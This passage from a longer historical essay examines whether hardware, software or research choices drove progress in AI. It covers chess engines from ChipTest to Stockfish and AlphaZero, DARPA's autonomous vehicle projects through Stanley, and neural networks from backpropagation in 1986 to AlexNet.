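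Grace has firmer evidence that software mattered. On equivalent hardware, Rybka 4.1 was rated about 200 points higher than an earlier version, Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, attribute a much larger share of the improvement to hardware. Using programs from 1957 to 2019, they found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and that computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings. However, software improved along with hardware over this period, and in that situation a statistical fit of this kind attributes much of software's contribution to hardware. The remaining 12% covers only improvements independent of computing power, so 88% is better read as an upper limit on hardware's share.

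### New programs on old computers

Running a modern program at the speed of an old computer avoids this problem. Hippke (2020) did this in *Measuring hardware overhang* with Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016 with a hand-written evaluation function. Hippke ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish and slower versions of itself, with some older programs for calibration, then worked out when ordinary computers had reached each speed. Stockfish matched Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at the speed of a 486 PC from 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory.

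Hippke revised the date in 2021. The first version had inferred chess speed from general measures of processor speed. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* used positions per second directly and estimated that Stockfish would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1997 home PC. The PC programs of the time did not reach that level until about 2006, so by this estimate better software would have brought it to PCs about nine years earlier.

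The date is still uncertain. Hippke lists a 1995 Pentium that ran Stockfish at 6,200 positions per second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds per move that the calculation assumes. Stockfish 8 was rated nearly 3,000 when searching that many positions per move, so the same figures could support a date before 1997. Modern programs' ratings also come almost entirely from games against other programs, so any comparison with Kasparov's rating is approximate.

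In these tests, the value of extra speed depended on how many positions Stockfish was already searching. Cutting it from 17.5 million positions per move to 8.7 million lowered its rating by 14 points, while cutting it from 8,500 to 4,300 lowered it by 335. No single figure for hardware's share of the improvement can therefore hold for the whole history of chess programs.

Hippke's ratings also give a rough upper limit on what better software could have done. ChipTest, Hsu's machine of the mid-1980s, examined 50,000 positions per second, or 9 million in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move. Stockfish 8 is rated almost 3,300 when it searches about that many positions per move. ChipTest's special hardware could not have run Stockfish, but a machine that searched at ChipTest's speed with Stockfish's skill would have outplayed Kasparov about a decade before Deep Blue did.

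### Splitting one gain

Hippke also compared two versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. A good PC processor became about eight times faster between those years. Eight times the computing power raised the old version, Stockfish 3, by 189 points. On a rating list that tests programs on equal hardware, the new version, Stockfish 13, was 379 points ahead of the old one. If the two gains simply add up, the ratings relative to the starting point are:

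| | 2013 processor | 2021 processor |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 | 0 | +189 |
| Stockfish 13 | +379 | +568 |

Hardware then accounts for 189 of the 568 points, or 33%, and software for 67%. Measuring the gains in computing power gives a similar split. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, so the better software was worth five doublings. The better hardware provided three, which makes software's share five eighths, or 63%.

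Hippke puts the hardware share higher, at 30–50%. The 50% is the hardware gain of 189 points divided by 379, but 379 is the gain from software alone, and the divisor should be the total gain from both. The 30% has the same error and uses a software gain of 631 points from matches between Stockfish versions, which tend to exaggerate differences. Corrected, it would be 23%. All these games lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke assumed, but did not test, that longer games would give the same result.

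### Running a program and discovering it

These experiments show that old computers could have run Stockfish, but developing it took far more computing power, so they don't show that a few better ideas could have beaten Kasparov years earlier. Programmers test a change to Stockfish by playing thousands of quick games with it. Hippke lists a 2021 processor that examines 71.5 million positions per second and a 1999 PC that examines 127,000, about 560 times fewer. A test that takes a day on the newer machine would have taken about a year and a half on the older one. Programmers in 1999 could have tested with shallower searches, but some changes that help a shallow search do little for a deep one.

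The point applies even more strongly to recent versions. In 2020, Stockfish 12 replaced its hand-written evaluation function with a small neural network. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) credits this change with a gain of about 80 Elo points. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that the developers trained the network to predict the score that the old function would give after a moderately deep search. They ran these searches in advance on modern machines, so the network can approximate the result immediately. Some of the 379 points counted as a software gain in the calculation above therefore came from hardware.

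Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, wanted comparisons to leave out such knowledge if producing it took more computing power than the older programmers could have afforded. He also pointed out that some software, such as neural networks, is better only because its programmers designed it for bigger machines. Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a large neural network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on old hardware, and some old machines could not have run it at all.

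Other improvements took little computing power to discover. In null-move pruning, the program tests what would happen if it skipped a turn. If its position would still be so good that the opponent would have avoided it, the program stops searching there. A programmer could think of this with pencil and paper. Sharing ideas also took little computing power. Robert Houdart, who wrote a leading program, said in an interview quoted by Grace that two decades earlier "you had to invent every part of a chess engine from zero". Grace found no general burst of progress after good programs became open source, though her data end in 2013.

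More work on software in the 1980s would probably have brought the victory over Kasparov forward by a few years. To bring it forward by the full nine or ten years, programmers would have had to find most of Stockfish's improvements without the machines its developers used to test them.

### Did chess lead AI astray?

AI researchers have often called chess the drosophila of their field, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed for experiments. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, argues that the focus on chess pulled AI towards brute-force search and away from more general questions.

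Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on chess programming distinguished programs that search every line to a certain depth from programs that follow only the promising lines, as people do. Shannon preferred the selective kind but described only the exhaustive kind in detail. Exhaustive search was easy to program and reliable, and it improved with every faster computer. After an exhaustive program, Chess 4.0, won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned selective search. Ratings and tournaments gave them steady, visible progress when other parts of AI had little to show. From 1980 there was also a $100,000 prize for beating the world champion. In Ensmenger's view, all this effort made computers much better at chess but produced little theory about intelligence. John McCarthy complained in 1997 that it was as if geneticists had spent their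 time breeding racing flies, which would have produced some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

Ensmenger makes a good case that tournaments narrowed computer chess, but it is harder to show that they held back the rest of AI. Many chess programmers were hobbyists with home computers, who were unlikely to have worked on general intelligence instead. The narrowing also happened in the 1970s and was largely the researchers' own doing, so it is weak evidence about the later change in what funders wanted.

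### AlphaZero

Geneticists found new uses for the fruit fly when mapping its chromosomes became routine. Ensmenger wrote that computer chess "had no such second act". Six years later, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, provided one with AlphaZero, which started with no knowledge of a game except its rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

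AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. A search uses these to concentrate on promising lines. AlphaZero learns by playing itself. Training adjusts the network so that its predictions move closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to the choices the search made. The improved network then makes the search stronger, which provides better examples for further training.

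*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), a fuller account, reports that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6 against the version of Stockfish that had won a major computer championship in 2016. AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Shannon's preferred approach had finally succeeded, using learned judgement instead of hand-written rules to choose which lines to follow.

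AlphaZero also shows how much more computing it can take to discover a method than to run it. It played on a machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, but learning chess took about nine hours of games generated by 5,000 of them, or roughly five years' work for a single chip. The idea of learning from play was old. Silver and colleagues cite a checkers program from the 1960s and several attempts to learn chess in the 1990s, but those researchers had nothing close to the machines that made the idea work so well for AlphaZero.

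This success answers only part of Ensmenger's criticism. It shows that work on games can produce general learning methods, but DeepMind first developed this one for Go, which has too many possible moves for brute-force search. Ensmenger had named Go as a game that might have taken AI in a different direction. Chess programmers also kept using exhaustive search. According to *PAWN* (2026), Stockfish 18 is rated 3692, and current versions combine alpha-beta search with a learned evaluation.

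AlphaZero's generality was also limited. The same algorithm learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

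## Self-driving vehicles, 1984–2007: one goal under two programs

Unlike a chess program, which is given the exact position of every piece, a self-driving vehicle has to work out from its sensors where the road is and what is on it, in time to steer or stop. DARPA began building such a vehicle in 1984 but cancelled the project within four years. It tried again in 2004, and that attempt led fairly directly to today's driverless taxis. The two attempts come close to a natural experiment because the agency and the goal were nearly the same, but computers, sensors, methods and funding all changed between them, so it is hard to say which change mattered.

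### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) was one of the three original military applications of Strategic Computing, the program for faster computers and AI that DARPA had announced in 1983. According to the Good Science Project, DARPA wanted a robot scout that could travel more than 30 miles at nearly 40 mph. DARPA estimated that the scout's vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, when ordinary computers managed 30 to 40 million. The agency hoped other parts of Strategic Computing would supply the faster machines. Clinton Kelly, who ran the project, asked vision researchers for a realistic timetable. He thought their answers were too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent". When they objected, he settled for a compromise that they still considered too hard.

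The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the main contract in August 1984. It built a box-shaped, eight-wheeled vehicle ten feet high, which carried an image processor and several Intel single-board computers that were essentially PCs. The software located the road's edges in a camera image, calculated the centre line and steered along it. For the second demonstration, the company added an experimental laser scanner to measure the distance to the ground and to obstacles.

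| Demonstration | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow about 1 km of paved road, using vision at least 75% of the way | 1,016 m at about 2 mph, 86% of it by vision |
| November 1985 | Drive straight at 6 mph, take a sharp curve at 2 mph and turn round at a junction, using vision throughout | Passed, with some erratic driving |
| November 1987 | Reach 12 mph and avoid obstacles | Reached 12 mph, averaged 9 mph and steered round trash cans at up to 5 mph |

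The vehicle met these targets, but its vision could work one day and fail the next. In autumn the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the tarmac and confused the software. Tree shadows, asphalt patches and dirt tracked onto the road by heavy vehicles also caused trouble. One program assumed that the road was flat, so it failed on hills. Its replacement coped with hills but not curves, and a program that coped with both ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Faster computers would have fixed the slowness but not the trouble with glare.

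The demonstrations also took time that Martin Marietta could have spent on better methods. In the two months before one demonstration, the company's engineers ran more than 400 tests, including 60 runs over the whole track. One subcontractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked on roads but not in a parking lot. The day after the November 1987 demonstration, a review panel visited the site, and Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon criticised the project as "too much demo-driven".

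The Army, the intended customer, had little interest in the vehicle. One officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988 under Jacob Schwartz, who preferred to fund technologies that were already advancing quickly. The first phase had cost more than $13 million.

### NavLab and ALVINN

Schwartz raised the budget of a smaller project, Carnegie Mellon's NavLab. DARPA's computing office had funded this converted Chevrolet van because it feared that Martin Marietta would have no time to test experimental software. NavLab carried its computers and researchers on board and had no public speed targets, so the team could test new methods at ten centimetres per second. It used the same type of laser scanner as the ALV, and both vehicles later carried Carnegie Mellon's Warp parallel computer. The main difference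 was that the NavLab team was free to experiment, and a graduate student, Dean Pomerleau, used the van to test a neural network that could steer.

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a network with 1,217 inputs. A camera image of 30 by 32 points supplied 960 of them, and the laser scanner supplied 256. The last input indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. The inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 outputs. Forty-five outputs represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the van took the direction with the strongest output. Pomerleau trained the network's roughly 37,000 weights by backpropagation, the method that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had published in 1986.

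Photographing enough different roads was hard, so Pomerleau wrote a program that drew 1,200 artificial ones. After 40 passes through these images, the network chose a direction within two steps of the correct one on about 90% of new artificial roads. It then drove NavLab along 400 metres of a wooded campus path at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather. Carnegie Mellon's hand-written program drove the same path twice as fast, but on a faster computer. That program had taken many months to develop, while the network had trained in half an hour.

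A later version learned by watching a person drive for about five minutes. Pomerleau explains in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network gets no examples of how to recover after drifting. He therefore shifted each camera image up to seven steps left and seven steps right, a quarter of a metre at a time, and calculated how the van should steer back from each position. This turned one image into 15 examples. To stop the network from forgetting curves during a long straight stretch, he kept a store of 200 varied scenes and mostly replaced the ones the network already handled well.

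This version used only the camera, had five hidden units and about 5,000 weights, and drove at 20 mph, the van's top speed. Pomerleau trained separate networks for dirt tracks, cycle paths, suburban streets and highways. They drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or they reached a difficult intersection. In Germany, Ernst Dickmanns had already reached 60 mph on the autobahn with hand-written software that tracked painted lines, though it worked only on highways.

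### The prize contests

In 2003 DARPA decided to offer a prize for a self-driving vehicle. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) states that only a few groups worked on the problem and that their vehicles were often very slow. These groups assumed that faster computers would eventually bring higher speeds. DARPA wanted vehicles to reach 15–20 mph sooner, and it wanted people who did not normally work on military problems to develop them.

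| Contest | Course | Time limit | First prize | Finishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 10 hours | $1 million | None of 15 finalists |
| Grand Challenge, October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 10 hours | $2 million | 5 of 23, four within the limit |
| Urban Challenge, November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets with traffic | 6 hours | $2 million | 6 of 11 |

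The vehicles had to drive with nobody on board and no remote control, although DARPA staff could stop them by radio. In 2004 teams could not use federal money to prepare. The best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck after 7.4 miles. Another flipped over at its first right-angle turn, and a football-sized rock stopped a third vehicle.

A year and a half later, 21 of the 23 starters got further than that. DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006) says the winner, Stanford's Stanley, averaged 19.1 mph. Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles averaged 18.6 and 18.2 mph, and a team from Louisiana averaged 17.5 mph. DARPA revealed the exact route only two hours before the start, so teams could not tune their software to it as Martin Marietta had on its own track. In this respect, the race resembled the hidden tests in speech recognition.

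The Urban Challenge also required vehicles to obey traffic rules and deal with other cars. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, ahead of entries from Stanford and Virginia Tech.

### How Stanley found safe ground

Stanley was a Volkswagen with five laser scanners on its roof, each aimed at the ground a different distance ahead. As the car moved, the scanners measured the height of many points on the ground. The software divided the ground into small squares and looked for nearby points that differed in height by more than a set amount, which would suggest a rock or a ditch.

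Because the car bounced, its software could misjudge the car's tilt. An error of half a degree would make a point 20 metres ahead seem about 17 centimetres too high or too low, so two scans of the same flat ground could suggest an obstacle that wasn't there. Stanley's software allowed for this by estimating the probability that a height difference was real, and it gave less weight to differences between measurements taken further apart in time. The Stanford team set the thresholds for detecting obstacles using data from a human driver, treating the ground the driver had crossed as safe.

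The lasers could detect obstacles reliably only about 22 metres ahead, which limited Stanley to about 25 mph. The camera could see further but could not measure height, so the software learned the colours of the ground that the lasers had just found safe and looked for similar colours further ahead. It kept relearning them as the surface and the light changed, and it handled changes in light much better than the ALV's fixed rules had. Stanley could go faster if the road ahead looked clear, and otherwise it slowed down until the lasers could check.

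Sebastian Thrun, who led the team, credits machine learning for much of the car's success in a passage quoted in *DARPA’s Impact on AI*, but also mentions extensive testing.

### Which changes were necessary?

| | ALV | Stanley |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Image processor and boards with 1980s PC chips, later a Warp | Six computers with ordinary laptop processors |
| Sensors | Camera and one experimental laser scanner | Camera, radar and five commercial laser scanners |
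| Position | Compass, distance travelled and a stored map | Satellite positioning as well as motion sensors |
| Methods | Mostly hand-written rules | Probabilities and learned classifiers |
| Funding | One main contractor with public milestones | Prize open to many teams |

Faster computers and better lasers were probably necessary for the desert race. The ALV drove across open country in 1987, but reached only about 3 mph and completed about three quarters of its test runs. 1980s computers could drive Dickmanns's vehicle at 60 mph on a marked highway, where the software only had to follow a few lines. Finding rocks on a dirt road at 20 mph takes much more calculation.

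DARPA's contests required satellite positioning because the agency gave teams the route as a list of coordinates. The satellite network was incomplete until the mid-1990s, and the US government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. A similar race in 1990 would have needed a different way of telling vehicles where to go.

Machine learning was less clearly necessary. The three vehicles behind Stanley finished within about 40 minutes of it, and Carnegie Mellon relied more on detailed maps its team had prepared in advance. But statistical methods had become common in robotics by then, and most teams would have struggled to combine readings from unreliable sensors without them.

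Changing the form of funding probably saved time, but vehicles could have reached this level without a prize. The best evidence that it saved time is the improvement between 2004 and 2005. Computers and sensors improved little in those 18 months, so most of the gain must have come from better software, more testing and more experience, although the two routes also differed. The prize helped fund that work by attracting teams. Applications rose from 106 to 195, and the 43 semi-finalist teams in 2005 had more than 1,000 members in total.

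Offering a prize also made it easier for DARPA to continue after a failure. Martin Marietta had lost its funding even though it met its targets. In 2004 no team completed even 6% of the course, but DARPA (2014) recalls that it announced another race the next day. DARPA owed no prize money and did not depend on any one team.

The contests cost more than the $2 million prize. DARPA also had to organise them and visit 118 teams, while universities, sponsors and volunteers covered most of the teams' costs. For the Urban Challenge, DARPA gave some teams up to $1 million each in advance. The contests also benefited from earlier grant-funded research, especially at Carnegie Mellon. A prize can speed up the last stage of such research, but it would have been a poor way to support early work such as Pomerleau's in 1989, when his van moved at half a metre per second.

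### Would steady funding for ALVINN have helped?

ALVINN, a neural network described in print by 1989, was an early use of a method that today's driverless cars rely on heavily, and it had funding. Pomerleau's paper lists support from the Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation and Strategic Computing itself, and NavLab kept going after the ALV ended.

By late 1994, Pomerleau had pushed ALVINN about as far as it could go, his colleague Todd Jochem recalls in Jalopnik's *They Drove Cross-Country In An Autonomous Minivan Without GPS. In 1995*. The network could not learn quickly enough or drive well enough on every kind of road and in all weather. Pomerleau replaced it with a new program, RALPH, which matched ALVINN on local roads within months.

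In July 1995 RALPH steered a minivan for 98% of a 2,850-mile trip across the United States. The researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, according to the Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*. The equipment and software had cost less than $20,000, and the van's only computer was roughly equal to a 486 PC. Pomerleau later told the university that the team had expected full autonomy to take another 10 to 20 years.

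Jochem and Pomerleau had no main sponsor for that trip and sold T-shirts to help pay for food and hotels. In Europe, a self-driving car covered more than 1,050 miles between Germany and Denmark at up to 111 mph, but Roos writes on History.com that Daimler then lost interest and cut its funding. With steadier support, these groups could have tested more vehicles on more roads, and drivers might have had reliable lane-keeping systems several years earlier.

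A fully driverless car needed much more than steering, and a larger network would have been very slow to train. ALVINN's workstation processed about 10,000 examples in five minutes of training. At 60 mph and 25 images per second, the 1995 trip could have produced about 4 million images. The same workstation could have trained ALVINN's network on each of them once in about a day and a half. With a network a thousand times larger, with about 5 million weights, a single pass would have taken about four years, and training usually needs many passes. Workstations were faster by 1995, but not nearly fast enough to make this practical.

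More money for ALVINN would therefore probably not have brought driverless cars in the 1990s. An earlier contest might have helped more. By about 2001, accurate satellite positioning was available to everyone, and laser scanners and PCs were good enough for some of the work. If DARPA had held its first race then, a vehicle might have finished two or three years before Stanley did.

Google co-founder Larry Page watched Stanley win and later persuaded Thrun to start the company's self-driving project, now called Waymo. Most of Thrun's early team had taken part in the contests. By late 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis were giving hundreds of thousands of rides a week in American cities, but only within limited areas.

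## Neural networks, 1986–2012: neglected idea or waiting for machines?

In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published the training method that Pomerleau later used for ALVINN. In 2012 Hinton and two students won the ImageNet contest with essentially the same method, and computer vision researchers soon followed them. This 26-year gap is the main evidence for the claim that research choices delayed AI by decades. If the method was right all along, the field could have put its effort into neural networks instead of expert systems and logic programming. The rival explanation is that nobody could have done much more with the method until computers became faster and labelled images more plentiful.

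### How a network learns from its errors

The method, backpropagation, works out how each weight in a network affects its error. A very small network is enough to show the calculation. It has one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 0.8, so the hidden unit's value is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the output is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the right answer is 1, the squared error is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. The computer then works backwards from the error:

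| Effect on the error of raising... | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the output | −2 × (1 − 0.4) | −1.2 |
| the second weight | −1.2 × 0.5 | −0.6 |
| the hidden unit's value | −1.2 × 0.8 | −0.96 |
| the first weight | −0.96 × 1 | −0.96 |

A negative result means raising the weight would lower the error. Training changes each weight by a small fraction of its effect on the error. If the fraction is one tenth, the weights become 0.596 and 0.86, the output rises to about 0.51 and the error falls to 0.24. Real units also pass their totals through a curve, because without one, several layers could do no more than one layer.

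Each step reuses the result of an earlier one, so one backward pass computes a correction for every weight. Testing the weights one at a time would mean running the whole network again for each one. But in the backward pass, every layer multiplies the correction by another factor. If each factor is 0.25, a correction shrinks to about a millionth after ten layers, and the earliest layers hardly learn.

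Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, credits Seppo Linnainmaa with publishing backpropagation in 1970 and Paul Werbos with proposing it for neural networks in 1982. He adds that computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, when Rumelhart's group showed by experiment that hidden layers could learn useful features. Schmidhuber leads a rival school of neural network research and acknowledges an apparent conflict of interest, so his views on who deserves credit call for some caution.

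### Reading digits and cheques

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network on 7,291 images of digits from American mail, each only 16 by 16 pixels. The network had about 1,000 units and 9,760 weights, and training took three days on a Sun workstation. The network misread 5% of the 2,007 digits set aside for testing.

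The network relied on convolution, which slides the same small set of weights across an image. Suppose the weights are −1, 0 and 1, and a row of points has brightness values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Multiplying each group of three neighbouring points by the weights and adding the products gives 0, 1, 1, 0. The result differs from zero only near the edge between dark and light, and the same weights would detect such an edge anywhere in the image. In a convolutional network, backpropagation finds the weights, so nobody has to choose them.

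*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes another version of the team's network. Its first layer had four groups of 576 units. Each unit took its input from a 5-by-5 patch of the image, and all the units in a group shared 26 weights, instead of the 14,976 each group would have needed without sharing. The next layer averaged neighbouring results, so that a slightly displaced stroke made little difference. Kunihiko Fukushima had built a network with a similar design in Japan about ten years earlier, but had not trained it by backpropagation.

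The program could cut its errors to 1% by declining to classify about 9% of the handwritten digits. About half of its mistakes came from digits that an earlier program had separated wrongly, and another quarter from digits that someone had mislabelled. The trained network ran on one signal-processing chip in a PC and could read ten to twelve digits a second.

In 1996 NCR put Bell Labs' digit recogniser into its cheque-reading machines. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) gives the recogniser's workload as several million cheques a day in the abstract and millions a month in the introduction, which is heavy commercial use in either case. The paper adds that a large proportion of commercial programs for reading printed or written characters used some kind of neural network trained by backpropagation. Companies had thus adopted the method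 for one narrow application within about ten years of 1986.

### Rebuilding the 1989 network

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, rebuilt the first of these networks to see what 33 years of research could add to it. The original images were lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST, a later standard collection, to the same size. He then made a series of changes, keeping each one as he added the next:

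| Version | Training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Original result, 1989 | 7,291 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's copy | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| Different formula for the error | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| Newer rule for adjusting the weights | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| Training images shifted by up to one point | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and simpler units | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| Karpathy's copy with more data | 50,000 | 2.74% |
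| All the changes with more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so that no unit comes to depend on particular others. The simpler units, called rectified linear units, output their total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Modern methods cut the error by about 60% with the data held fixed, while more data alone cut it by about a third. Most of the gain from methods came from ideas researchers could have had early. Pomerleau was already shifting camera images to train ALVINN, and Schmidhuber traces rectified linear units to a 1969 paper by Fukushima and a forerunner of dropout to 1990. These ideas, like some of the improvements in chess programs, took little computing power to think of.

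Trying them out would have been slow in 1989. LeCun's workstation took three days to train the original network, while Karpathy's laptop trained the copy in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast. Karpathy's final version passed through the training images 80 times instead of 23, which would have taken the workstation more than ten days. His test with more data used 50,000 images and 100 passes, about 30 times as many training steps as in 1989, and would have taken the workstation about three months.

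Karpathy also soon ran out of easy improvements. A larger network might have done better, but he concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer. His experiment therefore supports the claim that neural networks were neglected when it comes to reading digits, where a few more people might have halved the errors within years. It gives that claim much less support for harder tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs.

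### Signs of neglect

Thomas Haigh notes in *Communications of the ACM* that AI textbooks all but ignored neural networks in the 1980s, and that Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook gave them one chapter out of 27. LeCun had to arrange his own doctorate in France in the 1980s. He recalls on the podcast *Machine Learning* that his engineering school gave him an office and computers, but he needed a nominal adviser to sign the papers, and the man who agreed worked on neither neural networks nor machine learning.

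Interest in neural networks grew around 1990 and then faded again. In Communications of the ACM, the vision researcher Jitendra Malik recalls an inside joke that having "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chance of acceptance at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, even though the N stood for "neural". Many researchers had turned to support vector machines, which separate two groups of examples by the widest possible margin. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* describes the rise of these and related methods as interest in neural networks declined. These methods had a clearer theory, and training them meant solving a problem with a single best answer.

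Backpropagation offers no such guarantee. It may settle on weights that no small change can improve, even though much better weights exist elsewhere. In 1998 LeCun's team reported that this hardly mattered in practice, but Malik remembers people raising the same worry when AlexNet won in 2012. In a prologue added to the 2017 reissue of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that, around the time of the original paper, the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that it used a neural network and so gave no insight into designing a vision system. LeCun answers this kind of criticism in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, where he argues that working inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them.

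But the sceptics also had evidence. Malik, one of them, writes that neural networks had not done well on the tests his field cared about, and that vision researchers regarded MNIST as a toy. He told Hinton that only results on realistic images would convince them, a reasonable demand that Hinton's group met.

Some funders did support neural networks. In 1987 and 1988 DARPA had MIT's Lincoln Laboratory carry out a Neural Network Study, and it then set up a research programme in the field. The Postal Service supplied the digits for LeCun's work, and AT&T paid for it. Canada became the main centre of the later revival. Hinton had moved to Toronto partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on missile defence. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme under him that included LeCun and Bengio. Even Schmidhuber, who complains in *Critique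 of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* that the three cite one another heavily and neglect earlier pioneers, describes them as "CIFAR-funded collaborators".

CIFAR's money probably helped keep a small community together when grants were hard to get elsewhere, but it did not quickly solve the technical problem. Much of the group's effort went into unsupervised pre-training, which trains each layer on unlabelled examples before backpropagation adjusts the whole network. Malik writes that work on unsupervised methods brought little success on the main benchmarks. AlexNet came eight years after the programme started, and computers became much faster in that time.

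The turn to narrow applications probably did not cause the neglect either. Neural networks suffered mainly because researchers chose other methods. The leading AI laboratories had lost interest in them by the 1970s, when many of their researchers still aimed at general intelligence. Narrow work, such as reading ZIP codes and cheques, gave neural networks data, money and their first large commercial use.

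### Graphics chips

The argument that neural networks were waiting for machines rests on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that manufacturers developed to draw images for video games. An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores and devotes much of its area to storing data nearby and controlling the order of instructions. A GPU has hundreds of simple cores that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Neural networks mostly need this kind of arithmetic, because each layer multiplies long lists of inputs by weights and adds up the results.

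Researchers had tried running neural networks on graphics chips by 2004, but they had to write their calculations as drawing operations. In 2007 the chip maker NVIDIA removed that need by releasing CUDA, a system for writing ordinary programs for its graphics chips. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained networks up to 70 times faster than they could on a dual-core processor. Training a network with 100 million weights took about a day instead of several weeks. They list four earlier networks of the same general kind, which had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights. The largest networks gained the most speed because they kept all the graphics chip's cores busy.

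The strongest evidence that hardware had been the constraint came a year later, from a group in Lugano that included Schmidhuber. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used plain backpropagation, without convolution or pre-training, to train networks with up to nine hidden layers. They rotated, stretched and distorted the 60,000 MNIST training images anew before each pass, so the network almost never received the same image twice. Their best network had 12 million weights and misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, or 0.35%. The previous record, 0.39%, was set with a more complicated method. A graphics card made training about 40 times faster, and they concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

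The record did depend on hardware, judging by a rough calculation from figures given by Cireşan and colleagues. The best network took 114.5 hours to train with a graphics card, and would have taken about six months on an ordinary processor alone. On a processor from the late 1990s, which they put at no more than a twentieth as fast as the ordinary one, it would have taken more than ten years.

But Cireşan and colleagues also report that their networks got below 1% error in less than two hours. By the same arithmetic, this would have taken a late-1990s computer about two months. Until 2010 many specialists thought that deep networks could not learn by backpropagation alone. Someone willing to leave a computer running for a few months could have disproved this around 2000. Cireşan and colleagues wondered why nobody had published such a test. Here a mistaken belief, as well as a lack of machines,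 seems to have held the field back for some years.

In their prologue, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever blame the disappointments of the 1980s on too little labelled data and far too little computation. In talks, Hinton has also said that researchers started training from badly chosen weights and used the wrong kind of unit. Correcting those two mistakes would have required almost no extra resources.

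Schmidhuber emphasizes hardware more, under the heading "It's the Hardware, Stupid!" He estimates that computing has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941. At that rate, it was about 160,000 times cheaper in 2012 than in 1986. The timing of the breakthroughs fits his view. Within five years of CUDA's release, groups at Stanford, Lugano and Toronto had all used graphics chips to train much larger networks, so the lack of such a tool was probably what had held them back.

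Training large networks without graphics chips required a lot of hardware. At Google, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues used 16,000 processor cores for three days to train a network with a billion connections on 10 million images (*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, 2012). A year later, another group solved the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

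### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) combines the two explanations in *The Hardware Lottery*, arguing that researchers neglected neural networks largely because the available machines made them look worse than they were. An idea wins this "lottery" when it suits existing hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

Ordinary processors move data to and from memory through a narrow channel, which slows down the large matrix multiplications in a neural network. They ran symbolic programs, which apply rules and logic, comparatively well, and AI students learned LISP and Prolog, languages suited to writing such programs. Good software for neural networks became common only in the 2000s. A researcher who compared the two approaches in 1990 would have found symbolic programs easier to write and faster to run, which helps explain how sensible people could neglect a method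 that later succeeded.

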